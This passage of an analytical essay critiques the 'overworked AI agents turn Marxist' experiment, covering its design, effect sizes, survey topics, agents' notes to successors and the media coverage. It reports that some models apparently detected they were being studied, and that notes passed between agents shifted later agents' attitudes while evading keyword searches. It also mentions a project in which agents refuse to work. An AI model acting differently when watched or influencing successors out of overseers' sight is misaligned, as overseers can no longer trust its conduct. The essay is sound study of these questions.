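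Kabir and colleagues conclude that a refusal can reflect a lack of ability rather than a safety rule. An evaluator who sees a model refuse to argue a conservative position might otherwise assume that its developer forbade it. But removing any 71 features that a model relies on could damage its answers, and the researchers acknowledge that some failures may have come from a general loss of ability. The count of 7.3 also includes every feature that became active on a political statement, and many of Llama's features concerned topics such as programming or food. The comparison covers only two models, each with a separately trained autoencoder, so it is suggestive at best.

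The term "ideological depth" can also mislead, because it suggests firm conviction. Here it refers to something closer to ability, and a model that has it can argue either side on request. A high score would not show which side the model favours, if any.

### What models choose to do

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles in their answers to general questions with their decisions in detailed scenarios. But these decisions are also only answers, since they have no consequences for the model.

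*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tests something closer to a real choice. Twenty models from ten providers chose between tasks and then had to perform the ones they chose. They picked the short version more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting or converting units, than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues. All twenty had similar preferences over occupational tasks. These results are evidence of regularities beyond what models report about themselves, but the tasks were not political. The paper also cites Shen, Clark and Mitra, who found a substantial gap between the values that models state and the actions they take.

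In a political version set in the warehouse, a researcher would first ask a model, in many separate conversations, whether packers should have a say in their shifts. The same model would then draw up real schedules as an agent, and could consult the packers by taking extra steps. If it recommended consultation in 90 percent of conversations but consulted anyone in only 10 percent of jobs, its stated view would be a poor predictor of its conduct. The agent's written comments would not show whether it acts on its stated view, because they are further statements. The same applies to the notes that overworked agents leave for their successors in the experiment behind the "Marxist" headlines.

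An agent's actions, like a model's words, can follow from instructions. If an agent consults the packers because its system prompt mentions "employee engagement", that is no more evidence of sympathy for them than a model writing a union leaflet on request.

### Is it useful to say that models have attitudes?

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for describing political patterns in models' answers without making claims about the models' beliefs or mental states. When researchers ask models about politics repeatedly, the answers form fairly stable patterns that fit on the scales used for voters and legislators. The paper calls these patterns "LLM ideology" for short. It describes them as dependent on the role because its models answered as a voter, a legislator or a judge.

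Used this way, shorthand such as "this model favours unions" is often harmless. It is shorter than a list of prompts and percentages, and it gives readers a reasonable idea of what to expect from the model's next article about a strike.

The objection to the word "ideology" is that readers infer more from it than writers intend. People expect someone with an ideology to keep it when they talk to a different person, and to act on it even when it is inconvenient. Models can fall far short of the first expectation. In the persona experiments, a single label moved the largest models about a third of the way along the social scale. The word also draws attention away from the user, the system prompt and the developer, any of which may have caused the lean.

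Researchers can test whether "attitude" is a useful shorthand by checking whether it helps them predict a model's outputs. One researcher could predict the model's stance on 1,000 new requests from its supposed attitudes alone, and another from the system prompt, the user's politics and the developer's published rules. If adding the attitudes didn't improve the second researcher's predictions, there would be no reason to mention them. If it did improve them across new subjects, users and tasks, "attitude" would be a fair name for whatever the model carries from one context to the next.

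Showing that a model adheres to a theory would take stronger evidence. The model would have to distinguish the packers' old employer from a cooperative that the packers own, without anyone asking for Marxism, both in conversation and when acting as an agent. Evidence from inside the model could also help. Suppose researchers found a feature that was active when the model described the company's profit as exploitation in its own voice, but not when it quoted someone else saying so. If switching off the feature changed the model's verdicts on new cases but left the model able to explain Marx's theory correctly, the researchers would have separated holding the theory from knowing it.

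## The experiment that reported Marxist agents

The reports that AI agents had turned Marxist come from one experiment. In February 2026, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen, who study AI, published *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* on Free Systems, the newsletter of Hall's research lab.

*AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the idea for the experiment came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A few agents there had posted about Marxism, and other agents had upvoted the posts. The usual explanation was that models learn from left-leaning academic writing. Nguyen suspected that doing a lot of work for none of the reward might also lead a model to produce more Marxist text.

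### How the experiment worked

In each session, the researchers told a model that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They varied four things.

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds of revision with no explanation of what was wrong |
| Pay | Equal for all four workers, unequal by performance, unequal by coin flip, or higher for a human-operated system |
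| Manager | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

In the revision condition, the manager rejected the summaries even though they were adequate. The researchers call this condition GRIND and the easy one LIGHT.

They tested all $2\times4\times2\times2 = 32$ combinations of conditions in 3,680 sessions, or 115 per combination if they divided the sessions evenly. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had three separate runs. The instructions did not mention ideology. Crossing the conditions is a strength of the design because it separates the effect of the rejections from the effects of low pay or a rude manager.

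After the task, each model answered a survey on six topics, rating statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It also wrote tweets and op-eds about its experience.

The GRIND sessions had more rounds, more criticism and less explanation than the LIGHT ones, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. Extra conversation alone can change a model's answers. When Seckin and colleagues tried to make agents' beliefs more extreme, support for violent protest at first fell in both those conversations and the neutral ones used for comparison. The overwork study would need a similar control, such as agents that went through six rounds of revision with a clear reason each time. If their answers didn't shift, the cause would be arbitrary rejection rather than overwork.

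### How a small shift becomes a medium effect

All three models expressed less faith in the system after the GRIND condition. The shift was about 2 to 5 percent of the scale's six-point range (1 to 7), or 0.12 to 0.3 points.

The researchers say the raw differences are not large, but they consider them meaningful in standardised terms. The largest effect, in Sonnet, had a Cohen's $d$ of −0.6. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers:

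$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{GRIND}} - \bar{x}_{\text{LIGHT}}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{GRIND}}^2 + s_{\text{LIGHT}}^2}{2}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average answer in a condition and $s$ is the standard deviation, averaged over the two conditions. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The sign is negative because belief in the system's legitimacy fell.

Suppose that in 100 LIGHT sessions a model rates the system's legitimacy at 4 half the time and at 3 the other half. In 100 GRIND sessions it answers 4 only 20 times and 3 the other 80 times. The average falls from 3.5 to 3.2, a drop of 5 percent of the scale. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.4, so $s$ is about 0.45 and $d$ is about −0.66. That counts as a medium effect, although every answer in both conditions was a 3 or a 4.

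If a group of people's answers shifted by the same 0.3 points but had a standard deviation of 1.5, $d$ would be −0.2, a small effect. People's answers spread out because people differ in income, upbringing and party. Repeated sessions with one model have none of those differences, so their answers vary little and even a tiny shift can produce a large $d$. The usual benchmarks for $d$ come from research on people and are a poor guide here.

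The effect is unlikely to be due to chance. If the five runs were the same size, each had 368 sessions per work condition, and the standard error of a $d$ of 0.6 would be about 0.08. The researchers call their estimates conservative because the treatment was fairly weak. A harsher treatment might well have a larger effect, but they did not test one.

The numbers are also evidence against reading "turn Marxist" as a conversion. An average can fall by 0.3 because many sessions moved slightly or because a few moved a long way. If one GRIND session in ten fell from 4 to 1 while the others stayed at 4, the spread would increase so much that $d$ could be no larger than about 0.47. If Sonnet's $d$ of 0.6 corresponds to a shift of 0.3 points or less, many small movements are the more likely explanation.

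### What else moved, and what didn't

Sonnet was the only model that also shifted on other topics. After the GRIND condition, it expressed more support for redistribution, unions and criticism of inequality, and agreed more that AI companies are obliged to treat their models fairly. Lichtenberg describes this as the most dramatic support for labour rights, but the experiment found that Sonnet's support increased, not that it was high. Sonnet started as the least progressive of the three models on these questions, so it could have moved left and still ended up to the right of the other two.

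Neither pay nor the manager's manner made a big difference to attitudes in any of the models. This result supports the word "Marxist" least, because pay is the closest of the four conditions to Marx's subject, which is who gets the proceeds of the work. Nguyen had expected pay to matter, and told Lichtenberg that most people know the feeling of working hard "to make somebody else rich". Attitudes changed when a manager kept rejecting good work without saying why, which would annoy workers whatever their politics.

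The result for pay doesn't rule out that the models were responding to exploitation, though. They heard about pay only after finishing the task, whereas the rejections went on for five or six rounds, so pay may have been the weaker treatment. None of the conditions varied who owned the business or what it earned from the summaries. A Marxist would say Worker C was exploited even when all four workers received equal pay.

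### Six survey topics and the claims of Marxism

We can tell whether the survey could have detected Marxism by comparing its topics with the claims that distinguish Marxists from other critics of capitalism.

| Survey topic | Nearest Marxist claim | Who else could give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy of the system | Workers should overthrow capitalism | Anyone who thinks society is badly organised, including libertarians and religious traditionalists |
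| Redistribution | None | Social democrats, many liberals |
| Criticism of inequality | None | Followers of Rawls, many religious people |
| Unions | Workers learn to act as a class | Most Americans |
| Belief in meritocracy | None | Anyone who thinks that luck or family decides who succeeds |
| Companies' obligations to AI | None | Anyone who thinks employers have duties to workers |

None of the topics concerns the source of profit, the ownership of production or class as a relation to property. The last topic even fits poorly with Marxism, since the idea that a good employer has duties to its workers is closer to Leo XIII's teaching.

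The largest shift was on the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". It sounds the most Marxist, but it doesn't specify what is wrong with society or what should replace it, so someone who wants to abolish most government departments could agree with it.

The survey also had no statements about other kinds of discontent. An unhelpful manager who keeps citing a rubric resembles a bureaucrat at least as much as a capitalist. The researchers could have added a statement such as "Officials have too much power to tell people what to do". If agreement with it had also risen after the rejections, the models would have been expressing a general distrust of authority, which the survey could measure only where it overlapped with left-wing views. To test for Marxism itself, the researchers could have included a statement that most social democrats would reject, such as "A generous employer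 still exploits the people who work there".

The tweets and op-eds are no better as evidence. Among politically relevant words, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the most distinctive of the GRIND texts, but a distinctive word can be rare. "Unionize" could top the list if it appeared in only 4 of 100 GRIND texts and in none of the LIGHT ones. The tweets that journalists quoted express trade-unionist views. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) quotes one by Sonnet that reads "Without collective voice, 'merit' becomes whatever management says it is". One by Gemini calls for collective bargaining rights, which presuppose an employer to bargain with.

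Hall, Imas and Nguyen write that agents in the GRIND condition produced outputs that "look remarkably like class consciousness", by which they mean support for collective organisation and scepticism about meritocratic excuses for inequality. In Marx's tradition, though, class-conscious workers understand that they share an interest against the owners as a class. Lenin's "trade-union consciousness" fits these outputs much better. The researchers also apply their phrase to agents in general, although only Sonnet became more favourable to unions in the survey.

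### Notes to later agents

A model starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so developers often have an agent write down what it has learned in a file that later agents read. The researchers ran a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, which they call more preliminary, to test whether such files could pass the shift on to later agents.

Agents worked under the same conditions as before, then wrote two or three paragraphs for a future instance "working in a different setting". New agents read these notes and did the LIGHT version of the task. On average, those given notes from GRIND agents showed the shift in attitudes, even though their own work was easy.

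The notes rarely touched on politics but almost always discussed the working conditions. This is unsurprising, because each agent was asked for the most important things it had noticed or realised and told that the next job would be different, so advice about the rubric would have been little use. An ordinary work file, written to help with the same task, might contain much less about how the manager behaved.

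In the best-known note, Gemini 3 Pro tells a future Worker C to remember "the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to appeal. ThePrint's quotation ends there. The full note isn't a call to revolt, because Gemini then writes that if there is no way to appeal, the agent should guard against frustration and "simply execute the task as given".

Nguyen compared the effect to intergenerational trauma, though he said the comparison was loose. More plainly, the first agent's text became part of the second agent's prompt. The finding is still useful because it means a file can change a later agent's answers on political questions without containing any political opinions. A company that searched its agents' notes for words such as "union" would therefore miss the cause.

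### Playing the part of a frustrated worker

The researchers say that the agents are "roleplaying" in a sense, and that the rejections prompt a persona like that of people who do grinding work. They do not claim that the agents are conscious or hold political convictions.

Hall told Lichtenberg that models learn from a great deal of Reddit, where complaints about tedious jobs often come with complaints about late-stage capitalism, and that the rejections put the model into the context of those threads. Imas was more cautious, saying that nobody can tell whether Reddit or a textbook on the revolutions of 1848 is responsible. Imas is right that the evidence can't distinguish between these sources, since the experiment varied the work and not the training data.

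The broader idea of a persona fits other studies' findings, and the set-up makes it likely. "Worker C", the manager and the shared credits already suggest a workplace, and the rejections make it a bad one. The researchers could test this by sending the same rejections to a model with no job title, colleagues or pay. They could also tell some agents that Worker C is a conservative who values hard work. If those agents responded to the same treatment by praising self-reliance, the politics would come from the role.

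They also urge caution because the models differed in the attitudes they expressed and how they responded, so one early study cannot establish how common such shifts are or which way they usually go. Some outputs also showed clear signs that the model had detected it was in a study. A model that detects an experiment on working conditions may produce the reaction it associates with one, and nobody knows how much of the shift this explains.

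### From a question to a headline

The word "Marxist" appears in the post's title, which is phrased as a question, but not in its text. The first coverage stayed close to the post. Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* also used a question as its title, quoted the passage about the small raw differences, and referred readers to the original for its caveats.

The question had become a statement by 7 March, when Lichtenberg's article appeared in Fortune. The article also reports that the models "strongly endorsed" the need for radical restructuring. The researchers had written that models endorsed it *more strongly* after the GRIND condition, which would be true even if the average had risen from 2.8 to 3.1 and the models still disagreed on average.

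In an interview with Wired, Hall went further than the post and said that agents given grinding work "were more likely to embrace Marxist ideologies". The survey had not covered such theories. Climateer Invest's *Overworked AI Agents Turn Marxist, Researchers Find* (2026) excerpts Wired's article of 13 May under its original headline. The article quotes Hall's remark, but its opening summary omits "more likely" and describes agents that "consistently adopt Marxist language and viewpoints" under mean-spirited taskmasters, although the taskmasters' manner had made no big difference.

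Later versions added details that the experiment does not support:

- Futurism has agents that "spout Marxist theories of labor and capitalism" and use a shared file system to agitate among their co-workers. In the experiment, the agents wrote notes to future instances of themselves because the researchers told them to.
- Blaze Media's *Researchers discover AI bots turn into Marxists* (2026) has them leaning toward communism, and adds that a bot with far-left leanings is likely to apply them in other tasks. The researchers raised that possibility but measured no other tasks.
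- Myle, in *Stanford Study*, lists "measurable Marxist behaviors" and agents that discussed bargaining rights "spontaneously". The study measured answers and requested texts.

Most of these articles mention the role-playing explanation further down, and Gizmodo's *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose* correctly states that only Claude shifted on unions and redistribution. Hall also kept using the label himself, so the journalists did not invent it. In *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), an interview published by Stanford's business school in June, he says that "the Marxist attitudes persisted" through notes that had rarely mentioned politics.

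### Critics and defenders of the label

Subhamoy Maitra, a computer scientist at the Indian Statistical Institute, objected in The Wire that Marxism "is not reducible to complaints about overwork". It is a framework for analysing capital accumulation, commodity production and crises, and a chatbot's anti-corporate sentences in a simulated stress test do not amount to that. The survey supports his objection, since it contained nothing on these subjects. Maitra also argues that a model trained heavily on management literature would praise productivity and deregulated markets instead. That is plausible, but nobody has yet run the same experiment on such a model.

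A commenter on the copy of the Free Systems post in Imas's newsletter agreed that the experiment resembles exploitative work, but not that the two are equivalent. The commenter argued that human class consciousness depends on material interests and economic dependency, which agents lack. The commenter thought the notes were the important finding and needed no political framing.

The American Minervan's *Overworked AI Agents Turn Marxist* (2026), a blog post by a defender of classical republicanism, criticises a different inference. It quotes a socialist account on X that was pleased to see AI tell billionaires that "capitalism is trash and we need socialism", and argues that models repeat what people have written, so their outputs cannot show that Marx was right. This is correct, and would also be correct if the models had praised free enterprise. But the post and the socialist account both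 accept the headline's description of the outputs as Marxist, and the post disputes only why the models produced them.

flyingpenguin's *Why Stanford Says AI Agents Become Marxist* treats agents as witnesses who report the conditions of their use with unprecedented fidelity. The results don't support this. A faithful witness should respond to a coin flip that decides who gets paid, and the models' attitudes hardly moved.

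One reasonable defence of the label is that it was a joke most readers could get. Gizmodo borrowed its headline from the *Communist Manifesto* and wondered about "scab bots", and ThePrint put "Marxists" in quotation marks. This defence works for a playful title on an accurate article, but it is weaker for Hall's interviews, where he used the word as an ordinary description of the results.

The other defence is that "Marxist" is a fair summary in everyday speech. Many Americans would use it for someone who wants to unionise, dislikes hierarchy and thinks society needs radical restructuring, so they would learn roughly what the outputs were like. But other readers will take it to mean a theory. Even in the loose sense, it describes only Sonnet's broader shift with any accuracy, while "discontented" would be right for all three models.

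Hall, Imas and Nguyen make a stronger case for running the study than for calling the agents Marxist. Companies will have agents screen job applicants and decide insurance claims, and if tedious work changes how an agent weighs fairness in later decisions, it matters little whether the change is sincere. This argument assumes that the attitudes agents state carry over into their decisions. Hall told Lichtenberg that there is "no gap between what these agents say and what they do", and promised to test this. Other researchers have found substantial gaps between the values models state and the actions they take, so the test is needed.

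### The promised follow-up

By June, the test had not produced results. Hall told Gilson that there was "a lot more work to do" to connect the attitudes to behaviour. He gave the example of an agent that might summarise the news differently after becoming more Marxist. ThePrint reported that he was running more controlled experiments in what he called "windowless Docker prisons". Docker is software that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, which was meant to make it harder for agents to notice that they were in a study.

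*Our Free Systems Fall Grants program* (Hall, 2026), posted on 3 December under the web title "Claude goes on strike", presents projects that outside researchers completed in six weeks with the lab's funding, including one on AI agents at work. Refusing to work would be closer to behaviour than a survey answer is, but it wouldn't show why the agent refused. The agent might stop because its instructions were contradictory or because it was playing a worker who would stop. Apart from that project, no outside team seems to have repeated the original experiment, and newer models have replaced all three models it tested.

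### Rewriting the headline

"Overworked AI Agents Turn Marxist, Researchers Find" needs only a few changes to fit the data.

| Original words | What the experiment supports |
|---|---|
| Overworked | After repeated, unexplained rejections |
| AI agents | Three AI models |
| Turn | Shift slightly, in answers to a survey |
| Marxist | Less convinced that the system is legitimate |

The result might be "AI models express slightly less faith in the system after unexplained rejections". It would attract fewer readers, but none of them would come away thinking that a model had adopted a theory of profit. At greater length, three sentences can describe the findings:

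1. After a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explanation, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro expressed slightly less belief in the legitimacy of the system, by about 2 to 5 percent of the survey's scale, than after quick acceptance with clear feedback.
2. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to redistribution, unions, criticism of inequality and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment.
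3. In a smaller follow-up, agents with easy work showed a similar loss of faith on average after reading notes from agents whose work the manager had repeatedly rejected, although the notes rarely mentioned politics.
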